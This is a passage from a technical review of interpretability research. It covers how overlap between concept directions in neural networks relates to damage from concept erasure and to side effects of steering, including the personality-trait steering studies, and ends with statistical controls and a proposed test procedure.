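The adjustment matters because each activation has 8,192 entries but effectively varies along fewer than 100 directions. Two probes can differ greatly along the other directions, and this hardly affects their scores. For example, if the first entry has variance 100, the second has variance 1, and the two are uncorrelated, probes with weights (1, 3) and (1, −3) have an ordinary cosine of −0.8, so they look nearly opposite. But their weighted cosine is 0.83, because both scores depend mostly on the first entry.

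However, erasure experiments by Ying and colleagues show that good transfer between domains and loss of accuracy after a removal do not always go together. They first applied INLP to all domains together. After it had removed four directions, probes trained on a single domain were still accurate within that domain. They also used LEACE to erase the truth signal from some domains. Selected probes trained afterwards on a remaining domain were perfectly accurate there, but did no better than chance on the erased domains.

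The most likely explanation is that the model has redundant directions for truth, some shared between domains and others specific to one. A probe may transfer well because it uses a shared direction, but once that direction is removed, a refitted probe can use another. Accuracy near 100% can also hide a large loss of discriminability, which may be part of the explanation.

Anything that all inputs have in common also raises the cosine between averages. The vectors (10, 1) and (10, −1) have a cosine of 0.98, but if you subtract their average, (10, 0), they point in opposite directions. Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran into this problem in *Adversarial Concept Search* when they measured angles between concepts in language models. The angles mostly reflected the type of prompt and task until the researchers subtracted the average activation for each type.

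After this step, small angles between two concepts helped to predict when a model would fail to combine them, for example when it had to recall a particular fact in a particular language. The test measured accuracy without removing any concept, so it shows that overlap can accompany errors in a model's normal use, but not what deleting one of the concepts would do. A mean difference subtracts the shared background automatically, but that background may still affect the cosines between average inputs in the CIFAR-100 experiment.

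### Overlap between features that are never active together

Costa and Tolooshams studied overlap in sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite each activation as a sum of a few vectors from a large learned collection. Each vector is the output direction of one feature. The encoder determines which features are active and how strongly, and the decoder adds up their output directions to rebuild the activation.

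For two features, Costa and Tolooshams define the effective interference as

I = ρ × π × M

where ρ is the cosine between the output directions, π is the share of inputs for which both features are active, and M is the average product of their strengths on those inputs. With a cosine of 0.5, a pair that is active together on 20% of inputs with M = 0.5 has I = 0.05. So does a pair that is active together on 1% of inputs with M = 10.

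In sparse autoencoders trained on activations from the small language model Pythia-160M, the overlap between output directions rose during training, while effective interference fell from an early peak. Each autoencoder had 16,384 features, with about 40 active at a time. Increasingly, the features that overlapped were rarely or only weakly active together. Someone who looked only at the cosines would have concluded that interference was getting worse.

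Effective interference between two features is symmetric, but their effects on each other's detection can differ. The encoder has separate weights for each feature, which act as its detector. Let d₁ and d₂ be the output directions of two features and w₁ and w₂ their detectors. When feature 2 is active, it changes feature 1's score by w₁ · d₂ per unit of strength. This may not equal w₂ · d₁, the change that feature 1 makes to feature 2's score per unit of strength.

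For example, let

d₁ = (1, 0), w₁ = (1, 0)

d₂ = (0.6, 0.8), w₂ = (0, 1.25)

Each detector gives a score of 1 for its own feature at strength 1, and the output directions have a cosine of 0.6. Detector 1 also responds to feature 2, since w₁ · d₂ is 0.6, but detector 2 does not respond to feature 1, since w₂ · d₁ is 0. If feature 1 has strength 2 and feature 2 has strength 1, the activation is (2.6, 0.8). Detector 1 then gives 2.6 instead of 2, while detector 2 correctly gives 1.

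Removing the features also has asymmetric effects. Removing d₂ from the activation (1, 0) leaves (0.64, −0.48), so the frozen detector for feature 1 loses 36% of its signal. Removing d₁ from the activation (0.6, 0.8) leaves (0, 0.8), and the detector for feature 2 still outputs 1. The cosine between the output directions is 0.6 in both cases, so we cannot use it to predict which detector loses signal.

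When Costa and Tolooshams let the encoder's weights differ from the decoder's, pairs of features that were often and strongly active together tended to have overlapping output directions, but each feature's detector responded very little to the other's output. Deleting one feature's output direction from the activations should therefore hardly change the other's score, even if the cosine between the two output directions is large. Costa and Tolooshams did not test this by removing features.

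### How the results compare with the prediction

| Study | Measure of similarity | What was removed | What was measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues | Overlap of 20-dimensional subspaces | A subspace, by calculation only | Remaining squared length |
| Kwon and colleagues | Cosine between average inputs | An image class, by editing weights | Accuracy on other classes |
| Fraser and Wielopolski | Colour score | Red, from activations or weights | Error in rebuilt colours |
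| Wang and colleagues | Shared part of the target's region | An object, by 13 methods | Whether neighbours still appear in images |
| Ying and colleagues | Ordinary and weighted cosine between probes | Nothing in the comparison with cosines | Ranking of true and false statements in other domains |
| Lu and colleagues | Angle between centred representations | Nothing | Accuracy when combining concepts |
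| Costa and Tolooshams | Cosine, joint activity and strength | Nothing | Contributions to rebuilt activations |

None of these comparisons directly tests whether √(1 − c²) predicts the loss of discriminability. A direct test would require measuring the noise-adjusted cosine between two concepts, removing one by projection, and refitting a probe for the other. The subspace study matches the squared-length part of the formula exactly, but that part is a theorem and would hold for any activations.

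The experiments on image classes, colours and image generators provide better evidence, since their results could have contradicted the prediction. In all three, concepts more similar to the removed one were damaged more, and in the image-class and colour experiments the damage to dissimilar concepts was close to zero. Only the colour experiment includes a fitted curve, and its measure of similarity is not a cosine.

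Similarity therefore seems useful for choosing which concepts to check after a removal, but not for estimating how much accuracy they will lose. A low cosine is a weak reason to skip the check, because it may result from measuring in the wrong coordinates, as with the two probes whose cosine changed from −0.8 to 0.83.

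## Personality traits and sentence properties: perpendicular directions that still affect each other

When two concept directions have a cosine of zero, removing one takes nothing away from the other, but the model may still not handle the two concepts separately. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) gives the usual view that moving an activation along one direction also changes the other feature unless the two directions are perpendicular. Perpendicular directions would then be necessary for separate control, but they might not be enough.

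Researchers have mostly tested this by steering a model towards one concept and checking what else changes in its output. These side effects of steering correspond to the interference that removing a concept can cause.

### Steering one of the Big Five

Psychologists often describe personality with the Big Five traits: openness to experience, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism (a tendency towards anxiety and low moods). In *Do Personality Traits Interfere?*, Bhandari, Naseem and Nasim (2026) steered Llama-3-8B and Ministral-8B, two language models with about 8 billion parameters each, towards and away from each trait. Each trait's direction is the mean difference between the model's activations on texts labelled high in the trait and on texts labelled low, averaged over the model's layers.

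The steered models answered interview questions based on a personality questionnaire, and GPT-4o-mini rated the answers from 1 to 5 on each of the five traits. An effect is the average rating after positive steering minus the average after negative steering, so it can be at most 4 points. The table gives the effect on the steered trait and then the largest effect on any other trait, before and after the researchers made all five vectors perpendicular.

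| Steered trait | Llama, original vectors | Llama, perpendicular vectors | Ministral, original vectors | Ministral, perpendicular vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 3.1; neuroticism −3.5 | 2.9; neuroticism −3.0 | 3.3; agreeableness 3.3 | 3.1; agreeableness 2.8 |
| Conscientiousness | 2.9; neuroticism −2.9 | 2.9; agreeableness 2.6 | 2.2; neuroticism −2.0 | 2.4; agreeableness 2.0 |
| Extraversion | 3.0; neuroticism −3.1 | 3.0; neuroticism −2.5 | 3.1; agreeableness 3.3 | 3.3; agreeableness 3.0 |
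| Agreeableness | 3.3; conscientiousness 2.8 | 3.7; neuroticism −3.1 | 2.7; neuroticism −3.3 | 2.8; neuroticism −2.3 |
| Neuroticism | 3.1; agreeableness −3.1 | 3.2; agreeableness −3.1 | 0.7; extraversion −1.2 | 0.1; extraversion −1.1 |

Averaged over the five traits, the largest side effect fell only from 3.1 to 2.9 points in Llama and from 2.6 to 2.2 in Ministral. The side effects also remained asymmetric. With perpendicular vectors in Llama, steering openness raised extraversion by 3.0 points, while steering extraversion raised openness by 1.9.

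### Two ways to make vectors perpendicular

The perpendicular vectors in the table come from Löwdin orthogonalisation, which treats all the vectors alike. The older Gram–Schmidt method works through them in order, leaving the first unchanged and subtracting from each later vector its overlap with those before it.

Take two vectors of length 1 with a cosine of 0.6, a = (1, 0) and b = (0.6, 0.8). If Gram–Schmidt starts with a, it keeps (1, 0) and turns b into

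b − 0.6a = (0, 0.8), or (0, 1) after scaling to length 1

The new b has a cosine of 0.8 with the old one, so it has turned by 37 degrees, while a has not moved. Starting with b would have turned a instead and left b fixed. With five traits, the last one loses everything it shares with the other four, so the result depends on the arbitrary order in which the traits are processed.

Löwdin's method puts the vectors in the rows of a matrix D, puts their cosines in a matrix G, and computes G^(−1/2)D. For the same two vectors, this gives

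a' = 1.186a − 0.395b = (0.949, −0.316)

b' = 1.186b − 0.395a = (0.316, 0.949)

Each vector has turned by 18 degrees and has a cosine of 0.949 with its original. No other perpendicular pair of unit vectors is closer to the originals in total squared distance.

Bhandari and colleagues compared six treatments: leaving the vectors unchanged, Löwdin's method, a milder version of it, Gram–Schmidt, and two partial treatments that adjust only pairs with an absolute cosine above 0.5. One partial treatment removes all of the overlap between those pairs, and the other removes half. The milder version of Löwdin's method also produced perpendicular vectors, so it adds little to the comparison.

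They concluded that Gram–Schmidt destroyed the vectors' meaning, because the similarity between old and new vectors ranged from −1.00 to 0.63. But a similarity of −1.00 means that the new vector is the old one reversed, and Gram–Schmidt's subtractions cannot reverse a vector. A sign convention in the software probably reversed it. In Llama, steering "towards" conscientiousness with the reversed vector lowered conscientiousness by 3.0 points.

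Side effects were smaller in absolute size with Gram–Schmidt than with Löwdin's method. In Llama, they averaged 1.6 points with Gram–Schmidt and 2.2 with Löwdin's method across all 20 pairs of a steered trait and another trait, while the effects on the steered traits were about equally strong. In Ministral, the averages were 1.6 and 1.7. The benefit varied by trait, as one would expect because Gram–Schmidt treats the vectors unequally. Steering conscientiousness in Llama hardly affected three of the other four traits, while steering neuroticism moved the others by 2.5 points on average.

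Bhandari, Fay and colleagues (2025) reported in an earlier paper, *Activation-Space Personality Steering*, that cosines between trait directions ranged from 0.68 for extraversion and openness to −0.55 for agreeableness and neuroticism. Making all five directions perpendicular weakened the steering substantially, so they did this only for pairs with a cosine above 0.5. Their explanation is that some traits rely on shared meaning that the model needs to write coherently. They say that removing it pushes the steering vector away from the activations the model normally produces, and the model then responds poorly.

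The 2026 study supports this only in part. Löwdin's method hardly weakened the steering, but fluency ratings were lower under every treatment than in the earlier paper. For extraversion, they fell from 4.9 to 3.8 with positive steering and from 4.3 to 3.6 with negative steering. For openness, the corresponding drops were from 5.0 to about 4.4 and from 3.8 to about 2.8. The openness comparison is unreliable because steering moved openness by only 1.2 points in the earlier paper but by 3.1 in the new one, even with the original vectors, and stronger steering could have reduced fluency by itself. The extraversion comparison is fairer because steering moved that trait by 3.0 points in both papers.

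### Were the vectors perpendicular where it mattered?

Bhandari and colleagues orthogonalised vectors averaged over many layers but injected them at particular layers. *ORBIT* (2026) found that the same pair of attributes could be nearly perpendicular in one layer and strongly opposed in another. An averaged openness vector could therefore be perpendicular to the averaged neuroticism vector and still overlap with the neuroticism direction at the layer where it was added.

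The steering method may also have brought back some of the overlap. It projects the trait vectors onto a small shared subspace before injecting them, and three dimensions capture 96% of the variation among Llama's five vectors. Five vectors in three dimensions cannot all be perpendicular to each other, and the root mean square cosine between pairs is at least 0.41. If the subspace had only three dimensions, the injected vectors overlapped considerably, whatever their cosines were before projection.

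Hahm, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Couplings*, avoided both problems by removing the overlap separately at each layer. They also created the link between the two behaviours, by training Qwen3.5-9B on documents about invented characters with two unrelated traits. One character, Acaciawl, loves owls and acacia trees. After this training, the model expressed neither preference when asked about its favourite animal or tree. But when they steered it towards owls, it named the acacia as its favourite tree in up to 60% of its answers. The same kind of steering had no such effect on a model that had not been trained on the documents.

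They then subtracted the acacia direction from the owl vector. Steering with the result still produced the acacia preference in up to 70% of answers. For the other two characters, the rate fell from 90% to 80% and from 70% to 60%. These are the highest values across many layers and steering strengths, so changes of 10 points mean little, but the side effects clearly persisted. The subtraction removed only one measured direction for the acacia preference, and others may exist. Still, this is the best evidence that making two vectors perpendicular does not separate the behaviours, because the documents are known to have caused the link.

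### A language model as judge

Another weak point of the personality study is that GPT-4o-mini's published average ratings seem to rest on few answers. All five effects are multiples of a tenth when openness was steered, and multiples of an eighth when extraversion was steered. The standard questionnaire has ten questions about openness and eight about extraversion, so GPT-4o-mini seems to have rated the same eight to ten answers on every trait, using only answers to questions about the steered trait.

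This could inflate the side effects. A judge may read great enthusiasm in an answer about art as a sign of extraversion as well as openness. It could also produce some of the asymmetry, because answers to openness questions may reveal more about extraversion than answers to extraversion questions reveal about openness.

*PERSONA* (Feng, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared language-model judges with three human experts on 200 answers. The raters scored each answer only on the trait it was meant to show, and their ratings had an average correlation of 0.91. This result supports using such judges for the steered trait, but it does not test whether they confuse one trait with another.

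Feng and colleagues also found much smaller side effects. In Qwen2.5-7B, the directions for "nervous" and "careless" overlap strongly, with a cosine of 0.60. Steering towards nervousness raised the nervousness score from 13.0 to 96.8 out of 100 and the carelessness score from 2.8 to 18.2, so the side effect was only 18% of the main effect. In Llama, side effects were about as large as main effects even with perpendicular vectors. The cosine is therefore a poor guide to the size of a side effect when the models, vectors and scoring all differ.

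For their main results in *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs*, Ogasawara, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) gave Llama 2 questions with two possible answers and measured how strongly it preferred the one that showed a trait, which required no judge. The directions for wealth-seeking and myopia (favouring short-term rewards) were nearly perpendicular, with a cosine of 0.028, but steering one still affected the other. Varying the strength of the myopia steering changed the wealth-seeking score by a standard deviation of 0.57, and varying the wealth-seeking steering changed the myopia score by 0.32. Side effects in this experiment were larger for strongly overlapping pairs, which averaged 1.51.

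Ogasawara and colleagues reduced the average for overlapping pairs to 0.83 by setting each activation to a chosen level of each trait instead of adding a fixed amount along each direction. They also used coordinates in which changing one trait leaves the others' coordinates unchanged. Most of the gain seems to come from setting the level. Without these coordinates, the average was 0.98 when they set the measured trait first and 0.36 when they set it last, because setting the second trait partly undoes the first. The coordinates make the order irrelevant, much as Löwdin's method does.

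### Four properties of a sentence

Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *From Isolation to Entanglement*, studied simpler concepts with known labels. They generated sentences from a grammar that fixed the voice (active or passive), tense (present or past), sentiment (positive, neutral or negative) and domain (news, science, fantasy or other). They used sparse autoencoders to extract features from the models Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B.

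The features looked well separated when measured by correlation. Most helped predict only one of the four concepts, although each concept was usually spread over about ten features.

To test the features by steering, the researchers picked the one most correlated with each value, such as "past tense", and set it to five times its highest normal activation. Probes on the model's last layer then measured how the log-odds of every value changed. Selectivity is

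(change in the target value) / (sum of the changes in all values of the other concepts)

with every change counted as positive. If steering changes the log-odds of "past tense" by 2, and those of the nine values of voice, sentiment and domain by 4 in total, the selectivity is 0.5.

Across the two models and three types of autoencoder, the average selectivity ranged from 0.25 to 0.84. At 0.25, the side effects add up to four times the main effect, but they are spread over seven to nine values, so a typical one is about half as large as the main effect. At 0.84, a typical side effect is about 15% as large as the main effect. The most selective single feature scored 1.29.

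The researchers also varied the correlation between two of the values in the autoencoders' training sentences from 0.1 to 0.9, but higher correlation did not consistently lower selectivity. These side effects therefore do not seem to come mainly from correlated labels, unlike the overlap between neckties and moustaches in photographs. The strength of the steering may have contributed, since five times the highest normal activation is far outside what the model usually processes.

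### How later layers reconnect the concepts

A model does not act on the steered activation directly. Its later layers first transform it, and perpendicular vectors can affect the same output even if this transformation is linear. Suppose that steering openness adds (1, 0) to the activation and steering extraversion adds (0, 1). The later layers turn an activation (x, y) into

openness in the text = x + 0.2y

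extraversion in the text = 0.8x + y

Steering openness by one unit raises extraversion by 0.8, and steering extraversion by one unit raises openness by 0.2, even though the two steering vectors have a cosine of zero. To prevent these side effects, each vector would have to be perpendicular to the direction that the later layers use to produce the other trait. That direction can differ from the other trait's mean difference, as a probe direction can.

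Later layers are also nonlinear, so they can combine directions in ways that depend on the rest of the activation. For example, suppose that a unit in a later layer outputs

max(0, x + y − 1)

and makes the text more enthusiastic. Starting from (0, 0), adding (1, 0) or (0, 1) alone leaves the output at zero, but adding both raises it to 1. If the prompt has already put the activation at (0, 1), adding (1, 0) is enough. The same vector can therefore have a side effect with one prompt and none with another. Language models also write one word at a time and read back what they have written, so an enthusiastic first sentence can influence the rest of the answer.

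Mueller and colleagues checked for such combinations by steering two features at once and comparing the joint effect with the sum of the separate effects. The sum predicted the joint effect almost perfectly, with an R² between 0.98 and 1.00. The large main effects could mask small interactions, but the side effects in their experiment evidently don't require the features to interact. Feng and colleagues found the same in one example. Steering towards "inventive" raised carelessness by 0.7 points, steering towards "nervous" raised it by 7.7, and doing both raised it by 8.4.

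Linear mixing, as in the openness example, may therefore explain many side effects. These tests do not rule out that the later layers process each vector nonlinearly on its own. Mueller and colleagues also did not test long generated answers, in which early changes could build up.

Adding a perpendicular vector does not by itself cause side effects. In *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026), adding random perpendicular vectors to the steering vectors for formality, politeness and sentiment changed the result by an average of only about 0.12 standard deviations in Llama and 0.13 in Qwen. Apparently, most random directions have little effect on the later layers, while a direction that carries a personality trait does affect them, whatever its angle to the other traits.

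### When a side effect is correct

Some of these changes may be what a good model should produce. Personality traits are correlated in people and in the texts that models learn from, so a character who becomes less anxious may well become more sociable too. Feng and colleagues similarly attribute the cosine of 0.75 between "calm" and "dependable" to a cultural stereotype.

Correlation also limits how large a justified side effect can be. Suppose the model predicts each trait from the other as well as a straight line can. The two ratios of side effect to main effect, one for each direction of steering, then multiply to the squared correlation between the traits. With the perpendicular vectors in Llama, steering openness changed openness by 2.90 and neuroticism by −3.00. Steering neuroticism changed neuroticism by 3.25 and openness by −1.38. The product is

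(−3.00 / 2.90) × (−1.38 / 3.25) = 0.44

which corresponds to a correlation of −0.66. In people, openness and neuroticism are usually only weakly correlated. Some of the side effect may be realistic, but most of it probably reflects exaggerated associations in the model, the judge's ratings, or both.

In *RAVEL*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2024) studied the same question for facts about the world by testing whether they could change one attribute of a city in Llama 2 without changing the others. While the model processed a text about Paris, they replaced the part of its activation thought to encode the city's continent with the corresponding part from a text about Tokyo. If only the continent changes, the model should place Paris in Asia but still say that its people speak French.

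None of the five supervised methods tested could separate country from language, or latitude from longitude, although language and continent were separable. The best method explicitly trained its subspace to leave the other attributes unchanged. It scored 60% on cities and other entities not seen in training, where the score is the average of how often the intended attribute changed and how often the others stayed the same. Swapping the whole activation scored about 40%.

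For country and language, the failure may be reasonable. If Paris were in Japan, its people would probably speak Japanese. The link between latitude and longitude is harder to defend, since moving a city north need not change how far east it is. Huang and colleagues included this pair because the two attributes are only weakly correlated but both have numeric answers. The model may represent them together because both are numbers.

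Even a realistic side effect can be unwanted. Ogasawara and colleagues give the example of an AI therapist, which should be warm without being sycophantic. Before steering, their model preferred the sycophantic answer to 85.0% of the questions testing for sycophancy and the warm answer to 61.5% of those testing for warmth. Steering against sycophancy reduced sycophantic answers to 46.0%, but also reduced warm answers to 26.5%. Steering towards warmth raised warm answers to 66.0% and left sycophantic answers almost unchanged at 84.5%.

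Steering against sycophancy and towards warmth at the same time gave 30.0% for warmth when the two vectors were added, and 43.0% with the paper's method. Sycophancy was 51.5% in both cases. Even at 43.0%, warmth was well below its original level. Hardly any of the texts used to compute the two directions were warm but not sycophantic, so adding more texts of that kind might help more than further changes to the angle between the vectors.

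## Testing whether an asymmetry is real

Suppose removing concept A lowers the accuracy of a classifier for concept B by five points, while removing B lowers the accuracy of a classifier for A by less than one. The network may store the two concepts in a way that makes B more vulnerable. But the same result can appear for other reasons: removing almost anything harms B, one removal deleted more dimensions, one direction was estimated from too little data, or A's classifier could tolerate some damage before its accuracy fell. Researchers have developed controls for most of these explanations, usually to test whether a model uses a concept.

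### Random directions

The simplest control is to remove random directions and repeat the measurement. Henry (2026) did this for 17 concepts in 29 language models in *Geometric Evolution Maps*. Henry removed each concept's mean-difference direction partway through the model and measured how well the last layer still separated texts with and without the concept. Over 472 pairs of concept and model, removing the concept direction reduced the separation by an average of 66.3%, compared with 0.07% for ten random directions per pair. The concept direction had a larger effect than all ten in every pair. Henry excluded 21 other pairs, mostly from the GPT-2 family, in which removing the concept direction did not reduce the separation.

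A random direction is a weak baseline, because in a space with n dimensions its squared cosine with any fixed direction averages 1/n, which is between 0.02% and 0.2% for these models. The concept direction's effect was typically about 2,500 times as large as a random direction's, but Henry warns against treating this ratio as a measure of strength, because the ratio doubles when a model's width doubles.

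This control is even weaker for interference. If the directions for A and B have a cosine of 0.1, removing A deletes 1% of the squared length of B's direction. That is 40 times the average for a random direction in 4,000 dimensions, but it would hardly affect a classifier.

Jiang used a stricter control, removing random directions along which the activations vary about as much as along the probe direction. Removing these lowered the models' accuracy by at most 0.4%. Jiang found that activations vary very little along some probe directions. Researchers often rescale every entry of the activation to the same spread before training a probe. Converting the probe's weights back to the original scale then gives large weights to entries that hardly vary. In one pretrained model, the activations varied no more along the resulting direction than along a random one, and removing it lowered accuracy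 by 0.02%. Removing every direction from which a probe could read the concept eliminated almost all of the accuracy. If removing A does little harm to B, the removal may have changed the activations very little.

Another control would be to remove the directions of many unrelated concepts, one at a time, and compare how much each removal harms B. If removing A harms B no more than removing most other concepts does, there is no reason to think that A and B are specially linked.

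### The number of removed directions

Removing many directions has effects of its own. Haghighatkhah and colleagues showed this in 2022 with word embeddings, which represent each word as a vector. One mean projection hid gender from a linear classifier as effectively as 14 rounds of INLP.

After Ravfogel and colleagues ran INLP for 35 rounds, the similarities between word vectors unexpectedly agreed better with human ratings, with the correlation rising from 0.373 to 0.489. The researchers suspected that gender had been distorting the similarities. But most of the increase came between rounds 8 and 14, when a linear classifier could find little remaining gender information.

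Haghighatkhah and colleagues applied one mean projection, which gave a correlation of 0.385, and then removed 34 random directions. Over 500 runs, the correlation averaged 0.478, and INLP's 0.489 fell within the range that covered 95% of the runs. Removing 35 random directions without targeting gender gave 0.447. Most of the apparent benefit of removing gender therefore came from having fewer dimensions.

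The same mistake can happen when measuring damage. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) removed grammatical information from BERT and measured how often it still predicted the right word. BERT's accuracy before the removal was 94.1%.

| Removed property | Method | Directions removed | Accuracy afterwards | After as many random directions |
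|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relations | INLP | 779 | 8.7% | 4.7% |
| Grammatical relations | Mean differences | 41 | 79.5% | 94.0% |
| Detailed parts of speech | INLP | 765 | 14.6% | 4.9% |
| Detailed parts of speech | Mean differences | 45 | 65.4% | 93.9% |
| Broad parts of speech | INLP | 240 | 73.0% | 90.2% |
| Broad parts of speech | Mean differences | 12 | 86.9% | 94.1% |

Using INLP to remove grammatical relations left BERT with an accuracy of only 8.7%, but removing 779 random directions did even more harm. The INLP result is therefore no evidence that BERT relies heavily on grammatical relations. With mean differences, targeted removal did much more damage than random removal for all three properties.

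The random control for INLP probably deleted too many dimensions. The standard version of BERT has 768 dimensions, so removing 765 random directions leaves three dimensions and removing 779 leaves none. INLP's 779 directions cannot all be independent either, and removing them evidently left more of the space intact. A fair control should delete the same number of dimensions as INLP, which can be smaller than the number of directions.

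Jiang compares concepts at the same number of removed dimensions for a similar reason. In small networks with 128 dimensions, random removals began to noticeably hurt performance on one task after about 32 dimensions. If removing A takes 60 dimensions and removing B takes 5, some of the asymmetry may come from this general damage.

After the removal, Dobrzeniecka and colleagues also gave the model back the correct grammatical labels. For grammatical relations, this raised accuracy to 96.8% after mean-difference removal but only to 87.1% after INLP, so INLP had also destroyed other information. A similar test would help with interference when the labels for A and B are correlated. After removing A, one could give the refitted probe for B the true value of A as an extra input. If B's accuracy recovers, the probe had only lost A as a shortcut. If it doesn't, the removal deleted information about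 B itself.

### Uncertain directions

Concept directions are estimated from examples, so a different sample gives a different vector. Wenkmann and Garreau (2025), in *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, studied vectors that separate a fixed set of concept examples, such as striped objects, from N randomly chosen ones. They proved that the variance of the vector falls roughly as 1/N for several methods, including logistic regression and mean differences. Quadrupling the number of random examples therefore roughly halves the typical error. But the concept examples are also a sample, often of only about 50, so redrawing just the random ones understates the uncertainty.

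Random errors pull the cosine between two concepts towards zero. Let r_A be the cosine between two estimates of A's direction from independent samples, and r_B the same for B. In a space with many dimensions, independent errors are nearly perpendicular to each other and to the true directions, so

measured cosine ≈ true cosine × √(r_A × r_B)

If the true cosine is 0.6 and both r_A and r_B are 0.5, the measured cosine will be about 0.3.

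Such errors can also produce an asymmetry. With equal noise in every direction, removing the estimated direction for A reduces B's d² by a fraction of about r_A × (true cosine)². Suppose the true cosine is 0.6, r_A is 0.5 and r_B is 0.97. Removing A then reduces B's d² by 18%, while removing B reduces A's by 35%. The true cosine is the same in both cases, so the whole difference comes from estimating A's direction less precisely.

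With enough data, this error can be small. Henry used 250 pairs of texts per concept, and repeated estimates of a concept's direction at the same layer had a cosine of about 0.97. Directions change much more between layers. Henry divided each model into stretches of layers around the points where a concept was best separated, and the cosine between a concept's directions at the start and end of a stretch averaged only 0.285. A cosine between two concepts therefore applies only to the layer where it was measured, and both concepts should be removed at that layer.

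More data does not help if the direction includes something other than the concept. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues trained probes without any pictures of the objects the probes were meant to detect. These probes were almost as accurate as ordinary ones, and the average cosine between the two kinds was 0.62.

Probes for two different objects can have a higher cosine because both overlap with the direction for a scene. If the probes for sinks and toilets each have a cosine of 0.62 with a direction for bathrooms, that shared part contributes 0.62², or 0.38, to the cosine between them, even if their remaining parts are perpendicular to each other. On these assumptions, the shared part would account for most of the measured cosine of 0.44, and removing the sink direction would harm a toilet classifier mainly by deleting evidence of a bathroom. The real contribution is probably smaller, because the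 way the researchers selected the images raises the 0.62.

Quite different steering vectors can have similar effects, which is another source of uncertainty. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* computed vectors for five traits in two models, once as the mean difference and once as the direction along which the activations vary most. The cosines between the two versions ranged from −0.54 to 0.32, but the steered texts differed by less than 0.27 standard deviations in how strongly they showed the trait. The texts would also be this similar if neither vector had much effect, so the result is weaker evidence than it looks. The claim is still plausible, because later layers ignore many directions, and adding one of those to a steering vector changes the vector but not the output.

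For example, suppose the later layers use only the first of two numbers. Steering with (1, 2) then has the same effect as steering with (1, −2), but their cosines with another concept's direction, (1, 1), are 0.95 and −0.32. Removing (1, 2) deletes 90% of the squared length of (1, 1), while removing (1, −2) deletes 10%. The effect of steering therefore doesn't determine how much two concepts overlap, or how much damage a removal will do.

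### Removing every concept and testing all the others

Testing many concepts at once shows whether the loss for one pair is unusual. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2024) introduced targeted probe perturbation, which produces a table of such results. The method takes texts that each belong to one of several classes and trains a probe for each class.

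The next step is to find the features of a sparse autoencoder that contribute most to each probe. A feature's contribution is the dot product of its output direction with the probe's weights, multiplied by how much more active the feature is on texts in the class than on other texts. Researchers then set the top features for one class to zero, test the probes for all classes, and repeat this for every class. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to more than 200 autoencoders, removing between 5 and 500 features at a time.

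*The Signs Were Always There* (2026) summarises each table in a single score, which is the drop in accuracy for the removed class minus the average drop for the others, averaged over all removed classes. Here is an invented table of drops in percentage points.

| Removed class | Nurse probe | Teacher probe | Surgeon probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nurse | 30 | 2 | 12 |
| Teacher | 2 | 28 | 1 |
| Surgeon | 3 | 1 | 32 |

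The average drop is 30 points for the removed class and 3.5 for the others, so the score is 26.5. Removing "nurse" harms the surgeon probe four times as much as removing "surgeon" harms the nurse probe (12 points versus 3). Swapping these two numbers would not change the score, so anyone looking for asymmetries needs the table.

The drops in the table may overstate the lost information, because all the probes are frozen. *The Signs Were Always There* also points out that the score is biased toward methods that change the activations more. The labels are correlated as well, because each text belongs to exactly one class (a nurse can't also be a surgeon). If five classes are equally common and their means are equally far apart, the mean differences between each class and the rest have a cosine of −0.25 with each other. Removing one then deletes about 6% of the squared length of each of the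 others, even though no two classes are more closely related than any other two.

The largest set of results covering both directions comes from image generation. In *I-CARE*, Benitez Pereira, Escudero and Herranz Arribas (2026) made the image generator Stable Diffusion forget one concept at a time, using sets of 100 people, 100 dog breeds and 100 scenes. They used three methods that change the model's weights, which gave 900 edited models, and used each one to generate images of all 100 members of its set. For each method and set, this gives 9,900 ordered pairs of a removed concept and a different concept tested afterward. Their standard analyses don't compare the two directions, but others could do so with the published results.

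Removing some concepts causes more damage than removing others. With one method, forgetting sheepdogs and cattle dogs did the most harm to the worst-affected other breed, and forgetting spitz breeds did the least. Such differences produce asymmetries in many pairs. If removing A harms nearly every concept by 10 points and removing B harms nearly every concept by 2, an 8-point asymmetry between A and B is not specific to that pair. Subtracting each concept's average effect on the others, and its average loss when others are removed, would leave the part of the asymmetry that is specific to the pair.

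No measure of similarity predicted the damage well across all methods and sets. One of the better correlations, for scenes, was −0.278, which accounts for about 8% of the variation. Similarity was much better at identifying the concepts likely to be damaged most. With the same method, the most similar scene was among the five most damaged in 56 of 100 cases, compared with about 5 expected by chance.

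Benitez Pereira and colleagues also showed that the damage can depend on the data used for the removal. When they made the model forget football fields, they also trained it on images of things it should still draw correctly. If those images included other sports venues, the score for how well pictures of indoor basketball courts matched their description fell by 0.08. If they included no sports venues, the score fell by 15.5. They tested only one forgotten scene, but the difference is large enough to reverse an asymmetry, so the two removals in a comparison should use equivalent data.

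### A test for one pair

The following procedure is a synthesis of these controls, not a published protocol. It is for two concepts with two values each.

1. **Balance the labels.** Use equal numbers of examples with both concepts, only A, only B and neither. Fit the directions, train the probes and test them on separate examples. Train and test B's probe once among examples with A and once among those without it, then average the results, and do the same for A. Otherwise, differences in one concept act as noise for the other.
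2. **Estimate both directions in the same way.** Compute mean differences at the same layer from equal numbers of examples. Estimate each direction from two independent samples, and collect more data if the two estimates agree much less for one concept.
3. **Remove the same number of dimensions.** For a concept with many values, such as profession, choose two values at a time. After each removal, check that a new probe for the removed concept is close to chance. If one removal is much less complete than the other, the losses are not comparable.
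4. **Test frozen and refitted probes.** Report them separately.
5. **Express each loss in two ways.** Calculate the share of above-chance accuracy lost and the share of d lost. Calculate d directly from the probe's scores, not from its accuracy.
6. **Repeat with new examples.** Draw new examples at least ten times, and each time subtract A's share of d lost from B's. If there is no real asymmetry, ten independent differences will all have the same sign only about once in 500 experiments.
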